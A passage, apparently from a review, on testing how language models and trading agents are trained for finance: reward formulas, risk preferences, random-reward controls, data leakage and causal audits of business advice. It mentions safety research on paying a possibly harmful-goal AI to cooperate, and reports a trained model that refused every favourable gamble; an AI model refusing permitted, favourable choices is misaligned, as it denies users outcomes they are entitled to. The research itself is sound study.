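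Tavakoli and colleagues also tested reward formulas on US industry returns from 1990 to 2025. Each month, they estimated means and variances from the previous ten years and solved directly for the best portfolio, without using the trained agents. They used 10, 30 or 49 industries and seven methods of estimating risk, for 21 combinations.

The corrected reward reproduced the mandate's portfolio almost exactly in all 21 cases, but it didn't improve realised performance. With ten industries, the mandate's score on actual returns was −0.085 percentage points a month under the corrected reward and −0.072 under the squared-return reward. The portfolio with the lowest estimated variance scored +0.053, although it ignored expected returns.

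Errors in the estimates probably explain this. Ten years of data give poor estimates of average returns, and the squared-return penalty happens to rely on them less. A faithful reward applies the investor's preferences to whatever forecasts it is given. Bad forecasts will therefore lead to bad trades, so the mandate and the forecasts need separate tests.

### What could carry over to language models

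The agents in these experiments are small numerical networks, with two layers of 32 units, that turn a date and a market state into a holding. They don't read news or write advice. The bound also assumes that the designer can list every market state and that the agent's trades don't move prices, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model that reads financial news.

Other parts of the method would carry over. Before training, a designer can find the decision that maximises the reward, as in the example of 1.25 and 1.00, and compare it with the mandate. She can also invent small markets in which the correct holding is known, describe them to the language model in words, and check its answers.

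GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which pushes probability forecasts toward extremes, can also cancel the effect of a risk penalty. Suppose two answers recommend holdings of 1.25 and 2 in the example asset, and both are scored with the corrected reward. If the asset gains 30%, the rewards are 0.263 and 0.312. If it loses 10%, they are −0.138 and −0.232. The holding of 1.25 has the higher average reward, 0.0625 compared with 0.04. But each holding earns the higher reward half the time, and the division makes the gap between them the same size in both cases, so training favors neither on average.

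### When the reward is right and training still fails

In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO agents to act as a broker in a simulated market. The broker takes orders from clients, one of whom has private information, and offsets the resulting inventory by trading in the open market. The objective is the broker's final wealth minus a penalty on the square of the inventory left at the end. Earlier mathematical work had solved this game, so they knew the best trading speed in every situation. They also confirmed that their reward matched the objective and that dividing time into steps barely changed the best action.

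Trading speeds could range from −100 to 100. When uninformed clients placed no orders, the agent came fairly close to the known solution, with a typical error of 5.5. When they placed random orders, the error rose to 20.4. The agent's average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the known solution. An agent with a memory of earlier steps did worse, at −39.2.

The network could learn the right actions when trained on the solution as labels, with an error of 2.3 on test situations. Wong and Campajola ran this check only in the market without random orders, but the solution is a weighted sum of the inputs, so random orders add just one more term.

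A more likely cause was the critic, the second network that PPO uses to estimate future reward. The researchers tested it on two actions, 20 units apart, in each of 120 situations. It picked the better action 51.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The critic was good at recognising favourable situations, but training depends on telling good actions from bad ones.

Using the known solution to give more informative rewards at each step didn't reliably help. The average payoff rose by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.0 to 8.1. Starting from the solution itself worked slightly better. When the researchers halved the trading cost, PPO started from the old solution and closed 2.2% of the gap to the new one.

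GRPO has no critic, so a language model trained with it can't fail in exactly this way, but noisy rewards can still make it hard to tell which of two answers is better. Testing on small cases with known answers would reveal a failure here too.

### The risk attitudes language models start with

A language model's choices imply an attitude to risk even if nobody has trained it on a mandate. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this attitude in twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several small open models. They had each model choose between pairs of portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, by answering with a single letter without reasoning first. They read the probability of each letter from the open models, and estimated it for most of the commercial ones by asking the same question many times.

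They then found the value of β that best explained each model's choices under this formula, with returns in percent:

score = expected return − β × (variance + expected return²)

This penalises the squared return, so β isn't the same as the weight on variance in a mean-variance mandate. The penalty is a coherent preference, but an investor who cares about variance would need to convert β.

Every model was averse to risk, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while B has 12% and 30%. The penalties are 125β for A and 1,044β for B, so B scores higher if β is below 7 ÷ 919, or about 0.0076. By these estimates, Alibaba's Qwen 3 would choose B and Mistral's Ministral 3 would choose A. Two clients who gave the same instructions to different models could therefore get different portfolios.

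All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and they rarely ranked portfolios in a circle. But they were inconsistent when the choice was closer:

- **Position.** Seven open models saw each pair in both orders. When one portfolio offered more return for more risk, they chose the same position both times in 14% of pairs, whichever portfolio was there. When the two were about equally attractive, this rose to 42%.
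- **Irrelevant options.** Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others changed the odds between the original two. On the study's consistency index, where 1 means no change, scores ran from 0.12 to 0.92. A score of 0.12 corresponds to the odds changing about fifteenfold.
- **Wording.** Putting the same figures in a more compact format reduced β for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to indifference to risk. For Gemma 4, it hardly changed.

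Rewording the question changed Llama's β far more than switching between models did under the original wording, although Buchanan and Foster describe the models' preferences as broadly stable. When they asked four of the models for reasoning, the bias toward one position grew stronger.

### Setting a risk attitude by fine-tuning

Buchanan and Foster then trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen values of β, one near zero and one moderately cautious. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the odds implied by the chosen β and adjusted the model to match them. With β at 0.0045, B's score in the example above is 2.86 higher than A's. If one point of score changes the log odds by one, the model should choose B about 95% of the time. Further training terms discouraged the model from favouring an option because of its position or reacting to irrelevant options.

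This method doesn't use a reward, because the training data gives the model the correct odds for every pair.

On new pairs, the measured values were 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. The paper states that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but they fall just outside when the intervals are calculated from its reported standard errors. The differences from the targets are too small to matter to an investor. Bias toward one position almost disappeared. The effect of irrelevant options shrank in the near-neutral model but grew in the cautious one, whose consistency index fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

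The new pairs used the same kind of question as the training pairs. They show that fine-tuning can precisely set a model's attitude to risk in that format, but not whether the attitude would appear in an investment memo or a trade.

### Whether trained caution holds in new situations

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion carries over to new kinds of decision. Their purpose was AI safety. They reasoned that it would be easier to pay an AI system with harmful goals to cooperate if it preferred a modest, reliable gain to a gamble on a huge one. The training therefore concerns the model's own resources, not a client's.

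Their target was a utility function with constant absolute risk aversion:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars

Under this function, a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $38, so the model should prefer a sure $40. But it should take a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. The aim was to teach a particular degree of caution, so a model that refuses every gamble is too cautious.

The researchers wrote twelve versions of a description of such an agent, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put a description in the prompt of a frozen copy of the model, which served as the teacher. The student, which didn't see the description, answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty. Training moved the student's word probabilities toward the teacher's. Bridgewater's researchers combined this method, on-policy distillation, with a reward, but here the researchers used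 it alone and didn't score whether decisions were good.

The first three columns of results below give the share of correct choices on gambles with medium to astronomical stakes, presented as a list of options. The fourth gives the average across four new formats: a decision inside a longer document, a tool call, odds in words, and a budget to divide. The last column gives the share of favourable gambles that the trained model accepted in a test for excessive caution. For each base model, the trained model shown is the one of twelve that scored best on the listed gambles.

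| Model | Untrained | Description in the prompt | Trained | Trained, new formats | Trained, favourable gambles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 84.6% | 53.7% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 85.8% | 39.3% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 77.2% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 75.0% | 0% |

The two Qwen models improved only modestly on the listed gambles but did very well in the new formats, possibly because the instructions for the listed gambles told models to think briefly, while the new formats left them free to work out the utilities, as the description recommends.

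Gemma-4-31B scored highest of the trained models on the listed gambles, but it rejected all 64 favourable gambles in the test for excessive caution. When asked to divide a budget, it put nothing into the gamble every time, usually in an answer two tokens long. It got every choice right in the other three new formats, which tested for too little caution, so a developer who ran only those three would have concluded that training had worked perfectly.

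This model learned how much risk to accept more accurately by imitating worked answers. Dhoot and colleagues trained another copy on 1,000 worked gambles, including 300 in which two or three options were exactly tied. That copy averaged 82.9% in the new formats and accepted all 64 favourable gambles.

Training on the descriptions also made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward sooner to a larger one later, a change that an investor saving for thirty years would not want. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average share of such answers rose from 33% to 72%. Training the same model on an unrelated character, who looks after a mineral collection, raised it to 53%, so about half of the increase may have come from the training method rather than the risk aversion.

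When the models handled other people's money, the share of choices matching the target rose from 23% to 57% for Gemma-4-12B, but only from 21% to 26% for Gemma-4-31B. The small change isn't necessarily a failure, because under the description the model should follow a user's own preferences when handling the user's money. An adviser needs to do the same, and a firm's clients will have different mandates. A firm can change a prompt for each client without training another model, and putting the description in the prompt produced at least 84% correct choices on the listed gambles in all four models.

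## Showing that the reward caused the improvement

A model can improve during training for reasons unrelated to what its reward measures. Suppose a firm trains a model to pick stocks, using market returns as the reward, and the model's simulated profit for 2024 rises from 5% to 12%. The reward may have taught the model to read the news better. The profit could also have risen because the model's answers became more complete, which any training might cause, because its training data included what happened in 2024, or because it learned to pick a kind of stock that did well that year. The firm needs further tests to tell these explanations apart.

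### Training with random rewards

The first test is to train the same model on the same prompts with a reward that carries no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. They used GRPO and changed only the reward. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% on it before training.

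| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

A developer who had trained only with correct answers would have credited those answers with the full 29.1-point gain, although random rewards alone produced a gain of 21.4 points. In other model families, the effect didn't hold: Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly stayed flat or got worse under random rewards. The effect also shrank on questions from a 2025 competition held after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

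### Why a coin toss can help

When a coin toss decides the reward, every answer has an average advantage of zero, so the updates should cancel out over time. Researchers disagree about why they sometimes don't cancel out.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to the limit that GRPO puts on each update. If an update can raise a token's probability to at most 1.2 times its old value, a token at 50% can gain ten percentage points, but a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 points. The limit therefore favours what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to write its solutions as Python code, which it didn't run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without, and training raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%. The switch to code can't explain the whole gain, because even if every answer had used code and code answers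 had stayed as accurate as before, accuracy would have risen by only 11.5 points.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the limit, and the model often still improved. They argue instead that strong models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers for the coin toss to reward. This helps explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve, because a coin toss is as likely to reward a wrong answer as a right one.

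A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, and training with random rewards made it easier to recall the answers it had memorised. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards produced stable gains on problems the model couldn't have seen.

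*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorisation can't explain its results. The study trained copies of an OLMo model saved at different points in the model's original training. Random rewards raised one copy's score by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5% to 40.3%, but most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from the later part of the original training, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

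In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that training can strengthen an ability the model already has but doesn't use reliably, even when the reward contains no information about the answers.

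*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October survey of 58 studies, reports that the debate is still open. Each explanation may be right for some models. The practical lesson for testers is to run the control on the same starting model and repeat it, since one random-reward run can show a huge gain and the next none.

### The missing control in finance

No financial study appears to have published a random-reward run. This matters because most of the financial studies trained Qwen models, including those from Bridgewater, Intuit and Vanguard. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs that Qwen3-8B, the model that both Trade-R1 and Alpha-R1 started from, had memorised mathematics tests. That is a reason to run the control, though it doesn't show that their financial results are wrong.

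In Trade-R1, different rewards moved the reasoning score in opposite directions, so the reward clearly affected the reasoning. But in the Chinese test, all three rewards raised the return by similar amounts, between five and seven points. The model may have learned to pick better stocks from the market return, which all three rewards included, or any training with GRPO might have added about five points. A random-reward control would help to separate these possibilities.

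A financial version should scramble only the part of the reward being tested and leave the rest unchanged. For FinSMART, a tester could pair each article with the market reaction to another article chosen at random. The model could still learn how often stocks rise, and might learn to say "positive" more often, but it would learn nothing about which articles appear on days when stocks rise. If it earned nearly as much as the original model, then the original had learned little about reading the news from the market reactions. The original training took eight hours on one graphics processor, so even five repeats would be feasible.

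### Testing on events the model can't have read about

The next test uses events from after the model's training data ends, because a model can appear to predict events that its training data already describes. For example, a recent model might be given only news from January 2020 and asked to choose, as if it were that month, between an airline and a maker of video-calling software. It may pick the software company because its training data covers the pandemic.

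Remembering a small share of past price moves is enough to distort a backtest. Suppose a model has no skill, but on 5% of its daily trades it remembers whether the stock rose or fell. It guesses on the rest, so it is right 52.5% of the time. If stocks typically move by 1.5% a day, the remembered trades add 0.075% a day on average, or about 21% over a year before costs.

*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites evidence that language models remember past market data. GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 to within 1% for dates covered by its training data, but made far larger errors for later dates. The paper also cites a study in which most published trading agents based on language models no longer beat simple baselines after their training data ended. Leakage would produce such a drop, though changing markets could also explain some of it.

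Leakage doesn't explain every good result. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) used language models to trade on analysts' reports, and found that the strategy did better after the models' cutoff dates than over the full sample. The paper came out in February 2025 and used cutoffs of April and June 2024, so this test covered at most ten months.

The right start date for a test is also hard to determine. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) notes that a model's knowledge can end months before the date its developer gives, while *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites models with knowledge of events after their stated cutoffs. *FinCutBench* (2026) estimates the real boundary by asking financial questions about each month and finding where accuracy falls. Asking a model about its own knowledge is less reliable, as the title of *LLMs Don't Know What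 They Know* (2026) suggests. Starting the test after the model's release is simple and safe, because its parameters can't contain anything written later. Search tools need the same care, since a live search can return later articles, or old ones that someone has since edited.

### FinSMART's test period

FinSMART fails this test. Iacovides and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Meta gives March 2023 as the cutoff for that model's original training data. The test articles end in June 2021, so the entire test period, including the pandemic crash and recovery, falls at least 21 months before the cutoff.

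Their next-day trading, which they say avoids look-ahead bias, doesn't remove anything from the model's memory. A general association between certain companies and success in 2020 could raise the model's scores for those companies all year, even if it didn't remember any particular day's return.

The comparison with FinDPO partly controls for leakage, because both models started from the same base and could have memorized the same information. However, FinSMART's reward could have trained it to use that information, because knowing that a company did well helps predict its return. The same knowledge is less useful for matching a human's view of an article's tone. Leakage could therefore explain some of FinSMART's lead, and the study doesn't measure how much.

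Meta released the model in April 2024, so a cleaner test could now use articles from May 2024 to November 2026, which would provide 31 months of unseen events.

### The price of a clean test

Trade-R1's test began in July 2025, after the release of Qwen3-8B that April. This removes the leakage problem but leaves only four months of data. The standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years tested, so for four months it is about 1.7. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would need about four years of testing to be two standard errors above zero. The 31 months available for FinSMART would give a standard error of about 0.6.

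*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes the same dilemma, that long backtests are contaminated and clean ones are too short. Its proposed solution, FinCAD, estimates what a model would output from memory and subtracts that influence from its actual output. Other researchers train models only on text from before a given date, or hide company names in headlines. These methods allow longer tests, but a tester has to show that the method removed the memory without removing useful knowledge about how companies work. Starting from an older model, as in the suggested FinSMART test, is simpler, but that model may be worse at interpreting the news.

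### Changing the market and the random seed

A clean test can still mislead if it covers only one kind of market. Yang (2026), in *When Valid Signals Fail*, used a large Qwen3 model to turn daily news and company filings into numerical scores, such as how favourable the news was and how much it mattered. The reward then trained a separate trading agent on these scores and on prices, leaving the language model unchanged.

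Yang trained the agent on data from 2023 and 2024, then tested it on the first half of 2025, when US tariffs made the market volatile, and on the calmer second half. The table gives Sharpe ratios averaged over five random seeds (numbers that determine the randomness in training), with standard deviations in brackets.

| Information besides the basic price data | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
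|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 (0.62) | 0.81 (0.33) |
| News scores | −0.41 (0.69) | 1.00 (0.85) |
| Economic indicators | −0.01 (0.36) | 1.10 (0.70) |
| Both | −0.27 (0.28) | 1.04 (0.42) |

The news scores appeared to hurt the agent during the shock in the first half and help it in the second. A developer who tested only one half would have recommended or dropped them depending on which half it was. But neither difference was statistically significant. The loss of 0.42 in the first half is about one standard error, and the gain of 0.19 in the second is less than half of one. Holding an S&P 500 fund gave a Sharpe ratio of 1.76 in the second half, higher than any of the agents achieved.

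The news scores may have been weak from the start, although Yang describes them as valid signals that failed when the market changed. Yang used data from January 2025 to choose the best of six prompts for producing the scores, and in February that prompt's scores ranked stocks slightly worse than chance. The language model was also a July 2025 version, so its scores for 2023 and 2024 may have contained hindsight. If so, the agent would have learned to rely on the scores too heavily.

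Results can vary even more between periods. In *GIFT* (2026), a language model helps design a trading agent's observations and rewards. One version returned 41.2% in one test window and lost 15.8% in another. When the researchers repeated the main comparison with three more seeds, an ordinary agent earned slightly more on average than the GIFT agent in the last window.

Running more seeds shows how much a result depends on luck in training, but not how much it depends on the market, because five agents that trade through the same six months all face the same tariffs. A tester therefore needs several seeds in each of several market periods, and should choose those periods before seeing the results.

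### Comparing with supervised training on the same data

Even if the market data did teach the model something, reinforcement learning may not have been necessary. FinSMART differs from FinDPO in its articles, labels and training method, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. A more useful comparison would be a supervised model that starts from the same version of Llama and is trained on the same 30,000 articles to predict the same market reactions directly. Iacovides and colleagues don't report such a run.

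Software could combine FinSMART's table of rewards with the supervised model's estimates of how likely each reaction was, and calculate which label has the highest expected reward. Reinforcement learning would have to beat this simpler system to be worth using.

Tests for side effects should also include a model trained by imitation. Tu and colleagues counted how many factual questions models left unanswered. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model skipped 1,136, while a version trained by imitating reasoning skipped 102 and one trained with reinforcement learning skipped 103. The two trained versions also had similar accuracy on the questions that all the models attempted, at 10.5% and 10.0%. Someone who compared only the original model and the reinforcement learning version might have blamed reinforcement learning for a change that imitation also produces.

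The comparison should also be fair to the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt. In the random-reward experiments, the standard prompt format lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, so some of its later gain may have come from adapting to the format. Both models must also get the same number of attempts, because a model that succeeds on 40% of independent attempts has a 78% chance of at least one success in three.

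Ben Shoham and colleagues compared their trained model with commercial models and with its own starting point. They estimated that the trained model's advice would raise gross profit by 34% more than the starting model's. This second comparison is well matched because it holds the base model fixed, but showing how much of the gain depended on the rubric would still require a run with random rewards.

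### A checklist

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Train with random or shuffled rewards, several times | The model learned from the reward, when any training would have helped |
| Repeat the training on another model family | The method works in general, when it only brings out a habit of one family |
| Test on events after the base model's release | The model can predict markets, when it remembers them |
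| Test in several market periods, including a shock | The model has skill, when its habits happened to suit one market |
| Use several random seeds | One method is better, when it had a lucky run |
| Train a supervised model on the same data | Reinforcement learning was necessary, when the data was enough |
| Give the untrained model a good prompt and equal attempts | Training added an ability, when the original model had an unfair test |

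## Checking financial advice against business outcomes

A tester can compare a stock pick or a forecast with what happened next. Business advice is harder to check, because advice that nobody followed has no outcome. Even if the bakery's owner follows the advice and gets quotes from rival mills, nobody can observe the profit she would have made otherwise.

Ben Shoham and colleagues used the same judge to score their model's advice in training and testing, so they needed a separate check. They looked up how real businesses had fared after taking the kind of action the model recommends, and called this a causal audit.

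### Turning advice into an estimate

In the first step of the audit, a language model separate from the judge matches each recommendation to the closest of 60 listed business actions. For example, it might match the advice about rival mills to replacing a supplier. If no action fits well, it records no match.

The researchers then use past accounting records to compare businesses that took each action with businesses that took a different action from the list. They measure the outcome as year-over-year growth in gross profit. Comparing simple averages would be misleading, because businesses don't choose their actions at random. If bakeries mostly replace suppliers when their costs are already out of control, replacing a supplier will look like a cause of poor growth.

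Two neural networks adjust for this, using a numerical summary of each business's finances. A propensity model estimates the chance that the business takes the action, and an outcome model predicts its growth with and without the action. The formula that combines them is:

estimate = (m₁ − m₀) + (A ÷ e) × (Y − m₁) − ((1 − A) ÷ (1 − e)) × (Y − m₀)

Here m₁ and m₀ are the predicted growth with and without the action, e is the chance of taking it, and Y is the actual growth. A is 1 if the business took the action and 0 if it didn't.

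Suppose the outcome model predicts that a bakery will grow by 5% with a new supplier and 3% without one, and the propensity model gives it a 40% chance of switching. The bakery switches and grows by 8%. The last term is zero because A is 1, so the estimate in percentage points is

(5 − 3) + (1 ÷ 0.4) × (8 − 5) = 2 + 7.5 = 9.5

The formula starts with the predicted gain of 2 points and adds a correction because the prediction was 3 points too low. It divides those 3 points by 0.4 because only 40% of similar bakeries switch, so each bakery that switches represents two and a half similar bakeries.

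### Why the audit uses only averages

The 9.5 points are not a believable estimate for this one bakery. If the bakery had kept its supplier and still grown by 8%, the formula would have given 2 − 5 ÷ 0.6, or about −6.3 points. The same growth counts strongly for or against the action, depending on which choice the bakery made.

Real growth is also much noisier than in this example. *Observational Policy Ranking for SMB Financial Guidance from Multi-Action Accounting Logs*, a companion study by Harsola, Subrahmaniam and colleagues at Intuit (2026), used similar records to compare ways of choosing an action. The middle half of its prediction errors for gross profit spanned 44 percentage points. If only 5% of similar businesses take an action, the formula multiplies the error for each business that takes it by 20.

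Errors like these tend to cancel out over many businesses, and the average can be right even if one of the two models is wrong. Suppose bakeries like this one actually grow by 7% with a new supplier and 3% without, a true effect of 4 points, but the outcome model still predicts 5% and 3%. The 40% that switch grow 2 points more than predicted on average, and the formula multiplies this difference by 2.5. Over all the bakeries, the correction averages 0.4 × 2.5 × 2 = 2 points. Adding the predicted gain of 2 points gives the correct effect of 4.

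If the outcome model is right but the propensity model wrongly estimates 50%, the corrections average zero and the answer is again 4. If both models are wrong in these ways, the answer is 3.6. Statisticians call the formula doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be correct, as *Application of Propensity Score Models and Causal Estimators in Observational Studies* (2026) explains.

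Ben Shoham and colleagues therefore average the estimates within groups. For each action, they sort businesses into ten bands by their chance of taking it, and drop any band with too little data. Of the 60 actions, 49 had enough data to use, which gives a table of at most 490 cells. Each new piece of advice gets the average from the cell for its action and the business's chance of taking it. They don't apply the formula to new advice because the formula requires an outcome, and new advice has none.

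### What the audit found

The researchers collected advice from each model for 500 businesses and repeated this five times with different random seeds. The table gives the average estimated lift in gross-profit growth, the share of advice that fell in cells with a negative estimate, and the average for the worst tenth of the advice.

| Model | Rank on the rubric | Estimated lift | Share with a negative estimate | Average of the worst tenth |
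|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 1 | 0.0228 | 15.5% | −0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 6 | 0.0170 | 19.4% | −0.094 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 0.0104 | 23.2% | −0.100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 0.0082 | 32.7% | −0.124 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 0.0028 | 32.0% | −0.114 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | −0.0025 | 36.2% | −0.116 |

A lift of 0.0228 means about 2.3 percentage points of extra growth. For a bakery with a gross profit of $100,000, that would be $2,280 in a year. But the comparison is with businesses that took some other action, not those that did nothing. The negative figure for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore means that it recommended slightly worse actions than the alternatives. It doesn't show that following the advice would reduce profit.

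The trained model's lift is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6, the best commercial model tested. The makers of the commercial models have since replaced all of them. The untrained model was already ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.0066, more than half of the final lead, and training added 0.0058.

The untrained model came last on the rubric but second in the audit. Across all six models, the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.26, where 1 means the same order. Ben Shoham and colleagues explain that the rubric rewards well-formed advice, while the audit scores only the recommended action. On this account, the untrained model chose sensible actions but presented them poorly. Claude Opus 4.5, which served as the judge in training, did the opposite and came last in the audit.

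As the researchers argue, the disagreement shows that the audit isn't just another version of the rubric. But an audit full of errors would disagree with the rubric too, so how much weight to give the untrained model's second place depends on how well the audit measures the effect of advice.

### What the audit can't tell apart

In both the ribbon and flour examples above, the advice to the bakery's owner is to look for a better supplier. The mapper would probably assign both the same action, so the audit would give them the same estimate, although one saves $240 a year and the other might save thousands. If the audit can't distinguish them, it can't show that training taught the model what matters to a particular business.

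A model could do well in the audit without reading the accounts, by always recommending an action with a good record. Harsola and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with a baseline of this kind. Claude read each business's financial history, typically about 23,000 characters long, and chose one of 34 actions to raise gross profit. Its choices scored 0.031 on the study's scale, compared with 0.038 for recommending the most common action to every business and 0.022 for choosing at random, with common actions more likely. Each score had an uncertainty of about 0.03, so the study gives no evidence that reading the histories improved Claude's choices for gross profit.

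The audit of the trained model has no such baseline, and Ben Shoham and colleagues don't report which actions each model recommended. Training may have taught the model to match actions to businesses, or just to favour two or three actions with good records. Counting how often the model recommended each action before and after training would help show which.

The audit also leaves out advice that matches no action on the list, and the study doesn't report how much of each model's advice was left out. Suppose a fifth of the trained model's advice had no match and would have lowered growth by 1 point if followed. The model's average across all its advice would then be 0.8 × 0.0228 − 0.2 × 0.01, or about 0.016, which is below the untrained model's 0.0170 if all of that model's advice had a match. Unusual advice is the most likely to go unmatched, and it could be a model's best or worst.

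### Causes that the records don't show

Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model, but not against missing information, because both models use the same records. Suppose a bakery wins a contract to supply a supermarket. The owner spends more on advertising, and profit rises because of the contract. If the contract isn't in the accounts when she makes the decision, neither model can adjust for it, and the audit will attribute the rise in profit to the advertising.

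Harsola and colleagues found that businesses often made several changes in the same month, which causes a similar problem. If owners who raise advertising also tend to hire sales staff, the estimate for advertising will include some of the effect of the hiring. The researchers' software used fixed rules to infer actions from changes in the accounts. In a check of 1,000 detected actions, 95% were real, but the check didn't measure how many real actions the rules missed. A business whose action goes undetected may end up in the comparison group, which usually makes the action's effect look smaller.

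Economists have tested methods like this one by applying them to questions that a randomised trial had already answered. In 1986, Robert LaLonde used a trial in which a job-training programme had raised men's yearly earnings by about $886. When he replaced the trial's control group with people from ordinary surveys, the standard methods of the time often estimated large losses instead. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, reanalysed this data with modern methods, including ones that model who takes part. These methods mostly gave similar estimates once the data was restricted to comparable people. But they generally failed a placebo test, because they also estimated "effects" on earnings from before the training began.

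Intuit could easily run a placebo test by removing the year before each action from the financial summary and using growth in that year as the outcome. Replacing a supplier can't affect growth that has already happened, so an apparent effect would be a sign of a hidden cause. Ben Shoham and colleagues don't report such a test.

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) shows how large the error can be. It compares the results of 663 randomised advertising experiments on Facebook with estimates of the same effects made without the random control groups. The estimates came from a method that, like Intuit's, combines a model of who receives the treatment with a model of the outcome. For purchases and similar outcomes, the median increase was 5% in the experiments and 24% without the control groups. For earlier steps such as viewing a page, the figures were 29% and 83%. The researchers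 had more than 5,000 facts about each user but lacked some of the information Facebook's system used to choose who saw each advertisement.

Business owners differ from an advertising system, so the error in Intuit's audit could be smaller or larger. If the error raised every action's estimate by the same amount, it would have little effect on how the models rank. More likely, it makes the estimates too high for actions that growing businesses take and too low for actions that struggling businesses take. A model that tends to recommend advertising would then score too high relative to one that tends to recommend cutting costs.

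### What the confidence intervals leave out

The trained model's estimate has a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.0017, which doesn't overlap with any other model's. Ben Shoham and colleagues calculated it from the differences between their five runs. All five runs used the same mapper and the same table of estimates, so the interval measures only variation in the businesses sampled and the model's answers. If the table overstates the benefit of replacing a supplier by 3 points, all five runs contain that error.

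Harsola and colleagues instead resampled whole businesses, keeping each business's months together. Their best policy for gross profit scored 0.084, with an interval of about plus or minus 0.027, which is 16 times as wide. The intervals were still about plus or minus 0.02 for differences between two policies tested on the same businesses. If the table behind the audit is about as uncertain, neither the 0.0058 gain from training nor the 0.0124 lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is clearly different from zero. The audit's table may rest on more data, but the study doesn't report how many past records went into it.

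These wider intervals still don't account for errors in the propensity and outcome models, because Harsola and colleagues kept those models fixed. When they dropped the correction term and used only the outcome model's predictions, their best policy's score fell from 0.084 to 0.039, but the policy still tied for first place. The ranking at the top was therefore more stable than the size of the effect. The audit's figures are also more useful for ranking models than for predicting profit, as Ben Shoham and colleagues note.

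### Blind expert review

A firm could also ask financial experts to compare two pieces of advice for the same business without telling them which model wrote each. Experts would immediately see that the flour matters more than the ribbon, a difference that neither the rubric nor the audit reliably detects.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used blind comparisons to test models from OpenAI and other companies on work from 44 occupations. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. Finance experts agreed at almost the same rate in two studies of financial research, 71% in *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) and 71.1% in *ICBCBench* (2026). With this much disagreement, one expert's preference on one pair is weak evidence, but a few hundred pairs can show a clear pattern.

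Suppose Intuit had two experts each compare advice for 200 businesses, and a third settle the disagreements. If each comparison took an hour and the experts disagreed on 29% of the pairs, the work would take about 460 hours and cost about $46,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. If the experts preferred the trained model's advice 60% of the time, the 95% interval would run from about 53% to 67%, which would rule out a tie. Each comparison might take less than an hour, since a recommendation is shorter than most of the documents in *GDPval*.

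The choice of pairs matters too. Zhou and colleagues used pairs of answers that a plain rubric score and a score that also penalised false claims ranked in opposite orders. Experts agreed with the fact-checked score on 66.1% of these pairs and with the plain rubric on 19.9%. Intuit could do the same with businesses for which the rubric ranks Claude Opus 4.5's advice above the untrained model's and the audit ranks it below. If experts mostly agreed with the audit, the untrained model's second place would be much more convincing.

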